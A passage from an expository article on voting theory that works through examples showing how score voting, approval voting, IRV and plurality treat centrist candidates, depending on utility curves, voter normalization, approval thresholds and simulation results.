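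The proof also works on a map with several issue axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points is the sum of the squared distances along each axis, so applying the formula to each axis and adding the results gives the formula for the whole map. In physics, this identity is called the parallel axis theorem.

The five voters in the earlier example are at 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, so their median is 3 and their centroid is 5. Candidates stand at 3, 6 and 9, and each voter gives each candidate 100 points minus the squared distance between them.

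| Voter's position | Candidate at 3 | Candidate at 6 | Candidate at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 75 | 36 |
| 2 | 99 | 84 | 51 |
| 3 | 100 | 91 | 64 |
| 9 | 64 | 91 | 100 |
| 10 | 51 | 84 | 99 |
| Total | 410 | 425 | 350 |

The formula gives the same totals. The squared distances from the voters to the centroid are 16, 9, 4, 16 and 25, so S is 70. The candidate at 6 is 1 unit from the centroid and loses 5 × 1 + 70 = 75 points out of a possible 500. The candidate at 3 is 2 units away and loses 5 × 4 + 70 = 90, and the candidate at 9 loses 5 × 16 + 70 = 150.

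The winner, at 6, is nobody's first choice, so this candidate would get no votes under plurality voting and would drop out first under IRV. Three of the five voters prefer the candidate at 3, so the score winner here isn't the majority's choice.

S measures how spread out the voters are. A larger S lowers every candidate's total but doesn't change the gaps between totals, which depend only on the candidates' distances from the centroid. Rivals on both sides also can't defeat a middle candidate by taking most of the first choices. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and candidates stand at 2, 5 and 8, IRV eliminates the candidate at 5. With these scores that candidate wins, and would still win if the rivals moved to 4.9 and 5.1 and took almost all the first choices.

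Voters also care about things like competence, which can easily overturn a small lead in closeness to the centroid. Under the formula, the candidate at 6 beats the candidate at 3 by 15 points, or 3 points per voter. If all five voters took 4 points off the candidate at 6 for inexperience, the candidate at 3 would win by 410 to 405.

### The tug

We can picture each voter as pulling candidates toward their own position. The strength of the pull is the number of extra points the voter would give a candidate who stood slightly closer. If a candidate at distance d from a voter moves a small distance e toward them, the squared distance falls by about 2de. The pull is therefore proportional to distance, so a voter 6 units away pulls twice as hard as a voter 3 units away.

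Suppose the candidate at 3 had stood at 4 instead. The voter at 10 would have given this candidate 13 more points and the voter at 9 would have given 11 more. The voters at 1, 2 and 3 would have given 5, 3 and 1 fewer. The two voters on the right would have added 24 points and the three on the left would have taken away 9, so the candidate's total would have risen by 15.

The voters' pulls balance at the centroid, which is at 5. The voters on the left are 4, 3 and 2 units away and those on the right are 4 and 5 units away, so the distances on each side add up to 9. Anywhere else, one side pulls harder, and a candidate could gain points by moving closer to the centroid.

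A ruler who wanted to minimize the public's total loss would also choose the centroid, if each person's loss were their squared distance from the chosen position. *On Surfaces of Constant Societal Loss in a Model of Social Choice* (1972) considers such a "beneficent dictator", whose position is easy to find under mild restrictions. The paper suggests that candidates who can't find a position sure to win might adopt the dictator's.

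The pull depends on the debatable claim that voters with more extreme views have stronger preferences between candidates on the same side of them. In the example, the voter at 10 scores the candidate at 6 above the candidate at 3 by 33 points, while the voter at 9 does so by only 27. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) describes the same pattern in a model of two-candidate elections, where a voter's preference gets stronger with distance when both candidates are on the same side of the voter. Someone on the far right may care a great deal about electing a moderate rather than a leftist, or may think both are hopeless and give them nearly the same score. In the second case, the pull gets weaker with distance.

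### If everyone pulls equally hard

Now suppose that scores fall in proportion to distance rather than squared distance. A candidate who moves one unit closer to a voter gains the same number of points from that voter whether the voter is 2 units away or 8. All voters therefore pull equally hard, and on a line the pulls balance at the median, where there are as many voters on the left as on the right.

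This can change the winner. If the five voters give 100 points minus 10 points for each unit of distance, the candidate at 3 wins with 340 points, while the candidate at 6 gets 310 and the candidate at 9 gets 280. The voters and candidates have the same positions as before, and each voter ranks the candidates in the same order, but the strength of their preferences is different.

On a map with two issues, equal pulls balance at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the voters. For example, if four voters are at (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 6) and (2, 2), the centroid and the geometric median are both at (2, 2). If the voter at (6, 0) moves to (10, 0), the centroid moves to (3, 2), but the geometric median stays at (2, 2). The voter who moved still pulls with the same strength and in almost the same direction. The voters at (0, 0) and (0, 6) nearly cancel that pull, and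 the voter at (2, 2) can easily hold a candidate there against the small remaining pull.

Score voting also loses its guarantee under plain distance, because the candidate nearest the balance point may lose. *Distortion of Multi-Winner Elections on the Line Metric* (2024) proves that if two candidates are on the same side of the median voter, the closer one's total distance to the voters is no greater than the other's. The best candidate must therefore be either the closest on the left or the closest on the right, but could be the farther of those two.

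Suppose the five voters have only two candidates, at 1 and at 6. The candidate at 6 wins by 310 points to 300, despite being 3 units from the median while the candidate at 1 is only 2 units away. A candidate who moves left from the median soon passes the voter at 2 and is then moving away from almost everybody. A candidate who moves right enters the empty stretch between 3 and 9, where each step away from three voters is also a step toward the other two.

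If scores fall in proportion to squared distance, a candidate's total depends only on their distance from the centroid, so a candidate farther from the centroid can't beat a nearer one. On a two-dimensional map, positions with equal totals form a circle around the centroid. If scores fall in proportion to plain distance, these positions usually form a lopsided shape, so a candidate's direction from the centroid also matters. However, when voters are spread symmetrically along a line, both directions are equivalent and no candidate can beat the one nearest the median.

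Real scores could also fall between the two patterns. *Negative Representation and Instability* uses a curve in which utility is −√(a²d² + b²), where d is distance and a and b are constants. The curve behaves like squared distance when b is large compared with a, and like plain distance when b is small. If b is three times a, the best position among the five voters is about 4.3, between the median at 3 and the centroid at 5. Depending on how quickly the tug stops growing, the best position can be anywhere between those two points.

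### Rubber bands, strings and weights

Both kinds of pull have a physical model. In the first model, a board has a peg at each voter's position, and a rubber band connects each peg to a single loose ring. An ideal rubber band pulls twice as hard when it is twice as long, so the ring comes to rest at the centroid. In the second model, a string replaces each band. It runs from the ring, through a hole at the voter's position, to a weight hanging below the board. If the weights are equal, every string pulls equally hard whatever its length, and the ring comes to rest at the geometric median.

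In *Voting with rubber bands, weights, and strings*, Cervone, Dai and colleagues (2012) use these models to compare voting methods. They note that under the rubber-band methods a voter further from consensus "exerts a stronger tug". An online simulation of the same name lets visitors add votes and then release a red point, which settles where the forces balance.

These machines were built for ranked votes, however, and their pegs stand for rankings rather than political opinions. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, so each vote goes in one of six places. The winner is the candidate at the top of the ranking nearest the resting point.

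Suppose five voters rank three candidates Q, R, P and three voters rank them R, P, Q. With rubber bands, the point stops five-eighths of the way from the smaller group's peg to the larger group's. With strings and weights, it goes all the way to the larger group's peg, because five equal pulls beat three. The Borda count, a rubber-band method, here gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. R wins with 11 points to Q's 10, since all eight voters rank R first or second. With strings and weights, Q wins as the favorite of the five. Zwicker notes in *The Role of the Mean and of the Median in Social Choice* that, with the median version, when a majority of voters rank the candidates similarly, their ranking prevails.

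Approval voting also pulls the result toward an average. In *A voting rule based on the spatial median*, Zwicker shows that approval voting, the Borda count and letter grades based on average test scores all assign each ballot to a point, find the average point and pick the closest outcome. Lahaie and Shah (2016) study the methods of this kind that use rankings in *Neutrality and Geometry of Mean Voting*.

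These methods do not all necessarily favor centrists. They average ballots, while the centroid in the squared-distance proof is an average of opinions. Approval voting picks the outcome closest to the average ballot even if every voter approves only extremists. Averaging ballots leads to the candidate nearest the average opinion only when voters turn distance into scores in the right way.

### Two camps and a candidate in between

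How scores fall with distance matters most when voters are split into two camps. In *The 3-candidate left-middle-right scenario*, Smith (2006) puts Left at −1, Right at +1 and Middle between them, and considers three possible curves for the scores. Suppose five voters are at −1, five are at +1, and Middle is at 0. Everyone gives 100 points to the candidate at their own position and 0 to the one at the opposite end.

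| Score at distance d | Score for Middle | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − 25d² | 75 | 500 | 750 | 500 |
| 100 − 50d | 50 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 25(2 − d)² | 25 | 500 | 250 | 500 |

Middle wins easily with the squared-distance curve, ties with the straight line and loses badly with the last curve. Each of the ten voters has the same preference order under every curve, and Middle is always exactly at the centroid.

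Left and Right each average 50 points per voter, so Middle wins if its average score is above 50. Middle can win even if the two camps disagree about it. If one camp gives Middle 80 and the other gives it 30, the average is 55. Approval voting forces each voter to give Middle either 0 or 100, so the result depends on how many voters think Middle is good enough to approve.

One way to interpret the 50-point threshold is as the value of a coin toss between Left and Right, which is worth 50 points on average to each voter. Voters who honestly give Middle 75 would rather have the compromise than the coin toss, while those who give it 25 would rather gamble because they think a compromise is nearly as bad as losing. If most people in both camps feel that way, a method that adds up their scores is unlikely to elect Middle.

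When the camps are unequal, Middle needs more points to win. If seven voters stand at −1 and three at +1, Left gets 700 points. Middle still wins with 750 under the squared-distance curve, although seven of the ten voters prefer Left. Under the straight line, Middle gets only 500 and loses.

Researchers also use a bell-shaped curve, which is the main alternative to squared distance according to *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*. The two are almost the same for candidates close to the voter. Further out, the bell curve flattens, so a very distant candidate scores hardly lower than a distant one. Middle wins if the curve's standard deviation is more than about 0.9 units. With a standard deviation of 1 unit, the voters in both camps give Middle about 61 points, while Left and Right average about 57. With a standard deviation of half a unit, Middle gets about 14 and the other two average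 about 50. The simulations in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) use straight-line, squared and bell-shaped curves, which is sensible because the choice of curve can change the winner.

Even voters who base their scores on squared distance may not be able to do so for every candidate, because a score can't go below 0. Suppose the five voters at 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 use 100 − 4d² and give 0 to anyone more than 5 units away. The candidate at 3 now gets 280 points, the candidate at 6 gets 200 and the candidate at 9 gets 196, so the candidate nearest the centroid loses by a wide margin. Voters exert no pull beyond 5 units because they give every candidate that far away the same score. The voters at 9 and 10, for example, can't score a candidate at 1 lower than the candidate at 3.

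The curve matters much less if voters form a single symmetric cluster that thins out in every direction from its center. Then the candidate nearest the center wins under any curve that falls steadily with distance, provided all voters use the same one. Suppose candidate X is nearer the center than candidate Y. Each position on Y's side of the line halfway between them has a mirror image on X's side. A voter at the mirror image prefers X by exactly as many points as a voter at the original position prefers Y. But the mirror image is closer to the center, so more voters are there, and X has the higher total across all the pairs.

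Hinich and Ordeshook (1971), in *Social welfare and electoral competition in democratic societies*, found a similar divide when they asked whether electoral competition leads to the policy with the highest total utility. In their model, it does if voters' losses grow at an increasing rate with distance, as squared distances do, except when people abstain because they feel alienated. If losses can level off, the conditions are stricter and include at least a single-peaked electorate once each voter is weighted.

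So the dispute over whether American voters form two camps or three matters for score voting as well as for IRV. If the electorate has one large cluster in the middle, the claim that score voting favors the middle candidate depends little on how voters turn distance into points. But if there are two camps, the claim depends on voters in both rating that candidate well above halfway between their favorite and their least favorite.

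### When voters use the whole scale

So far, all voters have used the same formula, so 75 points represents the same distance on every ballot. Real ballots don't come with such a formula. Many voters may normalize their scores by giving their favorite candidate the maximum, their least-liked candidate the minimum, and the others scores in between. Normalized scores can still accurately reflect which candidates a voter likes and how the gaps between them compare, unlike scores that a voter exaggerates for tactical reasons.

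Smith notes that in the left-middle-right model, fully honest score voting would always pick the candidate with the highest total utility, because every voter's utilities range from 0 to 100. In general, the gap between the best and worst candidates is larger for some voters than for others, and normalizing hides that difference.

With squared distance, its effect has an exact form. Let R be a voter's range, the utility of their favorite candidate minus the utility of their least-liked candidate. To normalize, the voter subtracts the lowest utility from every score, divides by R and multiplies by the top of the scale. Subtracting the same number from all of a voter's scores makes no difference to who wins. Dividing by R gives the voter a weight, w = 1/R. The earlier proof works with these weights too:

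Sum of w(x − v)² over all voters = W(x − m*)² + a constant

The weighted centroid m* is the sum of each position times its weight, divided by W, the sum of the weights. The winner is the candidate nearest m*. The calculation excludes voters who like all the candidates equally, since they have a range of 0 and don't affect the result.

With candidates again at −1, 0 and +1, a voter at 0 has squared distances of 1, 0 and 1, so the range is 1. A voter at +1 has squared distances of 4, 1 and 0, so the range is 4. The voter at 0 therefore counts four times as much as a voter at +1 or −1.

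Normalizing also removes the extra pull of distant voters. A voter at 3 has squared distances of 16, 9 and 4 to the candidates, which gives a range of 12. This voter is three times as far from the candidate at 0 as the voter at +1 is, but has a third of the weight, so the two pull on that candidate equally hard. The same is true of every voter more than half a unit from 0. In this respect normalized squared distances work like plain distances, because no voter can score two candidates further apart than the full length of the scale.

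The weights can decide an election. Suppose four voters are at 0 and six are at +1. Each voter gives a candidate at distance d a score of 100 − 25d² on a common scale, then normalizes their scores.

| | Candidate at −1 | Candidate at 0 | Candidate at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each voter at 0, common scale | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| Each voter at +1, common scale | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Total, common scale | 300 | 850 | 900 |
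| Each voter at 0, normalized | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Each voter at +1, normalized | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Total, normalized | 0 | 850 | 600 |

The centroid is 0.6, so the candidate at +1 wins on the common scale. The weighted centroid is about 0.27, so the candidate at 0 wins with normalized scores. Normalizing here helps the candidate in the middle of the candidate field, even though the candidate at +1 is closer to both the median voter and the centroid. It gives extra weight to voters who are about equally far from all the candidates, and those voters may be far from the middle of the electorate.

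In economics, relative utilitarianism means normalizing everyone's utilities and adding them up. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) connects it with research on score voting. As the paper also explains, the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He didn't settle what the weights should be, so they need a justification. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) give one in *Relative Utilitarianism* by proving that, when people have preferences over lotteries, normalizing utilities from 0 to 1 and adding them up is the only method that satisfies their weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms.

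One of Arrow's original conditions is that society's choice between two candidates should depend only on how people compare those two. Normalized scores violate it. If the candidate at −1 in the last example doesn't run, the four voters at 0 give 100 points to the candidate at 0 and nothing to the candidate at +1, and the other six do the reverse. The candidate at +1 wins by 600 to 400. If the candidate at −1 does run, the six voters at +1 give that candidate their lowest score and raise the candidate at 0 from 0 points to 75. The candidate at 0 then wins by 850 to 600, although the candidate at −1 gets no points.

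## When does approval voting favor the candidate in the middle?

In approval voting, voters can only approve or not approve each candidate, even though they may like some more than others. A voter's approval threshold is how much they must like a candidate to approve of that candidate. When the middle candidate is a common second choice, as Begich was in Alaska, the winner may depend on where voters set their thresholds.

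### Approving everyone within a fixed distance

The simplest assumption is that all voters have the same approval radius r, meaning that they approve every candidate within distance r of their own position. A candidate's total is then the share of voters within r of that candidate.

Suppose voters' positions follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If r is 1, a candidate at 0 gets approval from everyone between −1 and 1, about 68 percent of voters. A candidate at 1 gets approval from everyone between 0 and 2, about 48 percent, and a candidate at 2 gets about 16 percent.

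Each candidate wins approval from voters in a window 2r wide, centered on the candidate's position. A candidate who moves slightly right gains voters at the right edge and loses voters at the left edge, so the move helps if there are more voters at the right edge. If voters follow a bell curve, the two edges have equal numbers of voters when the candidate stands at the center, whatever the radius. Only voters at the edges matter in approval voting, because a small move doesn't change anyone else's vote. In score voting, distant voters can also influence where a candidate stands.

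Rivals on both sides don't hurt a centrist under approval voting. If candidates stand at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the one at 0 gets 20 percent of first choices, against 40 percent for each rival, and loses under both plurality voting and IRV. Under approval voting, if voters approve every candidate within a distance of 1, the centrist wins with 68 percent approval to 62 percent for each rival. *Comparing Voting Systems for a Normal Distribution of Voters* (Rumpf, 2017) uses the same kind of model and also finds that approval voting favors centrists with close rivals on both sides more than plurality voting or IRV does.

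Voters can have different radii. According to Smith (2007), in *Yee Pictures illustrating voting method behavior*, the candidate nearest the center wins if a large electorate forms a bell-shaped cluster and each voter's radius is drawn at random from the same distribution. Among voters with any given radius, more approve of the candidate nearer the center than of one farther away, so the nearer candidate also leads when the votes for all radii are added together.

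But tolerance may vary with opinion. Suppose voters to the left of 0 approve anyone within 2 units, while voters to the right approve only candidates within 1 unit. A candidate at 0 then gets about 82 percent approval, and a candidate at 0.5 gets about 87 percent. Left-wing voters help elect someone on the right because they approve more candidates on the other side than right-wing voters do.

### Two camps again

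A bell curve favors centrists because so many voters are in the middle. A polarized electorate might instead have 45 percent of voters at −1, 10 percent at 0 and 45 percent at +1, with a candidate at each of these positions. If voters approve every candidate within a radius of 0.75, they approve only the candidate at their own position, so the middle candidate gets 10 percent and the others get 45 percent each. If the radius is 1, everyone approves the middle candidate, who wins with 100 percent to 55 percent for each rival. If the radius is 2, everyone approves all three candidates, and they tie.

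The middle candidate is the Condorcet winner at any radius and would beat either rival 55 to 45. But with a radius of 0.75, this candidate loses under approval voting, as well as under plurality voting and IRV.

The jump from 10 to 100 percent is so sudden because each camp stands at a single point. When the camps are spread out, a modest change in tolerance can still change the winner. In one example, half the voters form a bell curve around −1 and half around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The middle candidate then gets 31 percent approval to each rival's 44 at a radius of 0.75, 50 to 49 at a radius of 1, and 69 to 53 at a radius of 1.25.

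Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, work out how badly a shared radius can go wrong. They consider the best candidate to be the one with the smallest total distance to the voters. An election's distortion is the winner's total distance divided by the best candidate's, so 1 is a perfect result. If a share p of voters approve the best candidate, the worst possible distortion is:

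- (1 − p)/p when p is below 1/4
- 3 when p is between 1/4 and 1/2
- (2 − p)/(1 − p) when p is above 1/2

The distortion can be as high as 9 if 10 percent of voters approve the best candidate, and as high as 11 if 90 percent do. It has no limit if nobody or everybody approves the best candidate. Approvals provide little information about any candidates except those closest to the voter when the radius is very small, and they hardly distinguish between candidates when it is very large.

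These are worst cases, and results in ordinary elections may be far better. In the three-point electorate with a radius of 0.75, p is 10 percent, but the winner's total distance is only about 1.1 times the middle candidate's. Voters would also find it hard to aim for the safest range, since they would need to know who the best candidate was and how many others would approve that candidate.

### Where voters draw the line

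Voters with a fixed radius apply the same standard whoever is running. They could instead approve every candidate above the field's average, or always approve the same number of candidates. These rules differ most clearly when a new candidate enters the race.

In the table, voters' positions again follow a standard normal distribution. At first two candidates run, at 0 and 1, and then a third joins at 2. Voters who use the above-average rule measure their dislike of a candidate by squared distance.

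| Voters approve | Approval for candidates at 0 and 1 | Approval for candidates at 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone within 1 unit | 68%, 48% | 68%, 48%, 16% |
| Everyone above average | 69%, 31% | 80%, 100%, 12% |
| The nearest candidate | 69%, 31% | 69%, 24%, 7% |
| The nearest two | 100%, 100% | 84%, 100%, 16% |

The candidate at 0 is at both the median and the centroid, and would beat either rival one on one. If voters approve candidates by a fixed standard, this candidate wins both elections, and the newcomer doesn't affect the other two totals. *Three Unique Virtues of Approval Voting* (2024) counts this independence, which Arrow required and normalized scores lack, as an advantage of approval voting. The independence holds as long as voters keep the same standard when the field changes. A fixed standard helps a middle candidate when voters on both wings are tolerant enough to approve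 that candidate but not the opposite wing's.

Weber describes the above-average rule as sincere voting by people who know nothing about how others will vote. LeGrand (2008) notes in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting* that Merrill calls it "pure" sincerity. If a voter rates three candidates at 100, m and 0, the average is (100 + m)/3, which m exceeds when it is more than 50. The same halfway point decided the two-camp elections under score voting, but approval voting makes each voter's support all or nothing. The middle candidate gets 100 percent approval if everyone in both camps gives a rating of 51, and no approvals if everyone gives a rating of 49.

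With squared distance, the above-average rule favors the middle of the candidate field. Let c be the candidates' average position and s² the average squared distance of the candidates from c. By the parallel axis theorem, a voter at v has this average squared distance to the candidates:

(v − c)² + s²

For a candidate who stands exactly at c, the squared distance is (v − c)², which is always below the average unless all the candidates stand in the same place. Every voter, wherever they stand, approves a candidate at c. In the table, the newcomer at 2 moves the average position to 1, and approval of the candidate there rises from 31 to 100 percent. The newcomer has 12 percent approval but changes the winner to a candidate further from the center of the electorate.

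This result depends on the curve. If voters rated candidates by plain distance, those to the left of 0 would rate the candidate at 1 as exactly average and wouldn't approve of that candidate, so the candidate at 0 would win by 77 percent to 48. Smith uses another curve and finds that above-average voting gives centrists a "big advantage" in simulations with many candidates.

A new candidate can also make voters stricter. A voter who rates three candidates at 100, 60 and 0 approves the first two because they are above the average of 53. If another candidate rated 100 enters, the average rises to 65, and the voter no longer approves the candidate rated 60. If the new candidate is rated 0 instead, the average falls to 40, and the voter still approves the original two.

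If voters always approve two candidates, the middle candidate in a three-way race on a line gets 100 percent approval, because nobody ranks that candidate last. This advantage disappears if each wing runs a second candidate. In the electorate with 45 percent of voters on each wing, if new candidates join at −1.1 and +1.1, voters on each wing approve the two candidates on their own side, and the middle candidate's approval drops from 100 percent to 10 percent. If voters instead approved every candidate within a distance of 1, the middle candidate would still have 100 percent.

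Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, show that no fixed number of approvals always elects the Condorcet winner. They use an example with 17 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, A, C |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

A would beat B by 9 to 8 and C by 10 to 7 head to head. But B wins by 8 approvals to A's 6 if everyone approves one candidate, and by 14 to 13 if everyone approves two. A can win if some voters approve more candidates than others. For instance, if the voters who rank A second approve two candidates and everyone else approves one, A gets 13 approvals to B's 8.

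Approval voting also does badly on distortion when voters approve a fixed number of candidates. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, note that there is no limit to how bad the result can be if voters approve their top few, and they propose thresholds based on polls instead. Letting voters approve more candidates when more are running doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one version of approval voting in endolith's *Election simulator* (2016), voters approve the nearest half of the candidates, rounded down, so they approve only one when three are running.

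### If everyone approves only one candidate

Bullet voting means voting for only one candidate when the ballot allows more. If every voter does this for their favorite, each candidate gets as many approvals as first choices, so approval voting elects the plurality winner.

Another of Brams and Sanver's examples has seven voters. Three rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. These rankings fit a line with B in the middle. If all the voters approve only their first choice, A wins with three approvals, although A would lose to either rival head-to-head by 4 to 3. If C's two supporters also approve B, then B wins with four approvals.

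Brams and Sanver have a test for whether a candidate X could win with honest ballots, meaning that voters who approve a candidate also approve everyone they like better. The test uses the honest ballots that would help X most. Voters who rank X last approve only their favorite, and all other voters approve only X and the candidates they prefer to X. X still loses to a rival Y if more voters rank Y first and X last than prefer X to Y. If there is no such rival, X can at least tie for first.

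When three candidates stand on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last, so some set of honest ballots always elects that candidate. Other honest ballots may elect someone else, and in the seven-voter example any of the three could win. Critics such as Donald Saari and Jill Van Newenhizen consider this indeterminacy a flaw, while Brams and Sanver consider it a virtue because the result responds to voters' judgments of who is acceptable. Either way, the indeterminacy weakens the claim that approval voting favors centrists.

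The centrist may be squeezed out even if only some voters bullet vote. In the bell-shaped electorate with candidates at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, suppose a random sample of voters bullet vote and the rest approve everyone within 1 unit. The candidate at 0 loses once bullet voters make up more than about 22 percent of the electorate. Because the rivals are so close, the centrist leads them by only 6 points in approvals among the other voters, but trails them by 20 points in first choices.

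The Center for Election Science responds to this worry by arguing that bullet voting often makes no strategic sense, and it expects people to approve more candidates when more are running. This expectation is plausible for voters with a fixed standard, who will often find more candidates they like in a larger field. It is less clear for voters who approve candidates they consider better than average, because a strong new candidate can raise that average. Data from real ballots are needed to determine how many candidates people approve.

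### When voters see only two kinds of candidate

Approval voting always agrees with majority rule when every voter divides the candidates into a better group and a worse group, doesn't care who wins within either group, and approves exactly the better group. Brams and Fishburn prove that with such voters, whose preferences are called dichotomous, the candidate with the most approvals is the Condorcet winner. If several candidates tie for the most approvals, they also tie one on one, and each beats all the remaining candidates.

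The proof compares any two candidates, X and Y. Voters who approve both, or neither, have no preference between them. Voters who approve only X prefer X, and voters who approve only Y prefer Y. So:

approvals for X − approvals for Y = voters who prefer X − voters who prefer Y

If X has more approvals than Y, X also wins a two-way vote against Y, so the candidate with the most approvals beats all the others. This also rules out cycles like the earlier three-voter one, because in a cycle A's approval total would have to be higher than itself.

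Brams and Fishburn also prove that no other ballot on which people vote for candidates without ranking them has this guarantee. Suppose one voter likes A and B, another likes A and C, and a third likes A and D. All three like A, but each is indifferent between the two candidates they like, so under plurality voting they might vote for B, C and D and leave A with no votes. Maniquet and Mongin (2011), in *Some Aggregative Theory of Dichotomous Evaluations*, add that with dichotomous preferences, ranking candidates by approvals satisfies Arrow's independence condition. They prove that no other method does so while treating all voters alike and obeying a version of the Pareto principle, which requires X to rank above Y if some voters prefer X and nobody prefers Y.

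However, the theorem doesn't imply that the winner will be in the middle. If 45 percent of voters like only Left, 45 percent like only Right and 10 percent like only Middle, Left and Right tie for first. Each would also beat Middle one on one by 45 to 10, because voters on the opposite wing dislike both candidates equally and have no reason to vote. Middle was the Condorcet winner in the earlier version of this electorate only because voters on each wing preferred Middle to the candidate on the opposite wing.

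Dichotomous preferences also fit poorly with the spatial model, where candidates are usually at several different distances from each voter. Theorists often assume them anyway, and Barbaro and Kurella write in *Dichotomous Preferences* that there has been little research on whether real voters have them.

The guarantee can fail once voters have three levels of preference. For example, three voters are at 0 and two are at 3, while candidate A is at 0, B is at 2 and C is at 5. The three voters at 0 rank the candidates A, B, C, and the two at 3 rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival 3 to 2.

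| Approval radius | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

A wins with a radius of 1, but when the radius is 2, every voter approves B and B wins. The three voters at 0 still prefer A, but they now approve both candidates, so their preference no longer affects the difference between the two totals. In this example, greater tolerance changes the winner from A, the candidate nearest the median of 0, to B, the candidate nearest the centroid of 1.2, even though a majority prefers A.

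## In simulations, how close to the center are the winners?

Anyone can build an example with a handful of voters in which almost any method elects the middle candidate, or rejects them. Simulations are harder to rig because researchers generate thousands of elections at random. They count each election under several methods and record how often each method picks someone near the center. The results depend heavily on how widely the candidates are spread compared with the voters, and on how the simulated voters decide whom to approve.

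### Four candidates close together

Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, simulated elections with four candidates, four issues and either 21 or 1,000 voters. Earlier studies had often assumed that every ranking of the candidates was equally likely, which leaves the electorate without a meaningful center. According to Hayes (1987), in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, Chamberlin and Cohen instead drew each voter's position on the first issue from a bell curve and made each later position a noisy copy of the one before, so voters' opinions on the four issues were correlated. They drew the candidates' positions the same way, with a spread smaller than, equal to or larger than the voters'.

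The table shows how often each method elected the candidate nearest the center, the next nearest, and so on. There were 1,000 voters, and the candidates were much closer together than the voters. The figures come from a reprint in Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems*.

| Method | Nearest | Second | Third | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 87% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Borda count | 81% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
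| Coombs | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| IRV | 33% | 33% | 29% | 5% |
| Plurality | 23% | 27% | 12% | 38% |

Coombs is a variant of IRV that eliminates the candidate with the most last-place rankings instead of the fewest first-place rankings. This raises the most central candidate's share of wins from 33 to 75 percent, because few voters rank a central candidate last.

Drawing lots would elect each candidate 25 percent of the time. Plurality voting elected the most central candidate slightly less often than that, and the least central candidate won most often. Accurate Democracy explains that a candidate on one edge has no competition for the voters on that side, while the others split the first choices near the middle. Under IRV, the least central candidate won only 5 percent of the time, but the other three won about equally often.

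In 13 percent of the elections, the Condorcet winner wasn't the most central candidate, probably because of sampling error. "Center" means the middle of the theoretical distribution, and if 1,000 voters are drawn from that distribution, their midpoint will be slightly off-center. When the candidates are so close together, a small shift can change which one a majority prefers.

Chamberlin and Cohen didn't test approval or score voting. The most similar method in their study is the Borda count, which in effect makes every voter score the four candidates 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its 81 percent is encouraging for score voting, but real score voters can choose the gaps between their scores, which matter a great deal.

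IRV elected the Condorcet winner more often when the candidates were further apart. With 1,000 voters, it did so in 32 percent of elections with closely bunched candidates, 60 percent when the candidates were as spread out as the voters, and 84 percent when they were more spread out. Plurality voting did so in 27, 33 and 70 percent. With bunched candidates and only 21 voters, IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 72 percent of elections instead of 32, so simulations of small committees are a poor guide to large elections.

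Hayes objects that the correlations between the four issues, which ranged from 0.28 to 0.83, were arbitrary, and that the results therefore don't generalize well. This is a reason to distrust the exact percentages, but the effect of bunching appeared again in a study that varied the correlations.

### Merrill's simulations

Approval voting entered the comparison with Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*. Merrill used two measures. Condorcet efficiency is how often a method elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Social-utility efficiency compares the winner's average utility with that of a random candidate and the best candidate:

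100 × (winner − random) / (best − random)

If a random candidate would give voters an average utility of 60 and the best candidate would give them 64, a voting method whose winners average 63 has an efficiency of 75 percent. A method that does worse than choosing a candidate at random has a negative efficiency.

Merrill also varied the relative dispersion, which is the standard deviation of the candidates' positions divided by that of the voters' positions (Merrill 1988, *Glossary*). Candidates are as spread out as voters at 1.0 and half as spread out at 0.5, as might happen if most candidates courted the voters in the middle.

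The table covers elections with five candidates and 201 voters, all with positions drawn from bell curves. Each range covers four electorates, with two or four issues and with opinions on those issues either uncorrelated or correlated at 0.5. Voters ranked candidates honestly, and under approval voting they approved every candidate they considered better than average. The figures come from Merrill's 1988 book, as reprinted by Accurate Democracy. Hayes's plurality and approval figures match these for the electorates with uncorrelated opinions.

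| | Condorcet efficiency, dispersion 1.0 | Condorcet efficiency, dispersion 0.5 | Social-utility efficiency, dispersion 1.0 | Social-utility efficiency, dispersion 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 57 to 81 | 21 to 42 | 64 to 93 | −1 to 52 |
| IRV | 78 to 97 | 34 to 72 | 88 to 98 | 40 to 82 |
| Approval | 74 to 84 | 73 to 82 | 96 to 98 | 95 to 98 |
| Candidate with the highest total utility | 83 to 90 | 80 to 86 | 100 | 100 |

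At a dispersion of 1.0, IRV elected the Condorcet winner more often than approval voting did in all four electorates. At 0.5, approval voting was ahead in all four, by as much as 39 percentage points. Approval voting's rate hardly changed between the two dispersions, while the rates for IRV and plurality voting fell.

The table doesn't include score voting, but the last row shows how it would do if voters honestly reported their utilities on a common scale. The score winner would also be the Condorcet winner in 80 to 90 percent of elections. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the small electorate, since the average and the median usually differ a little among 201 voters, which can produce different winners.

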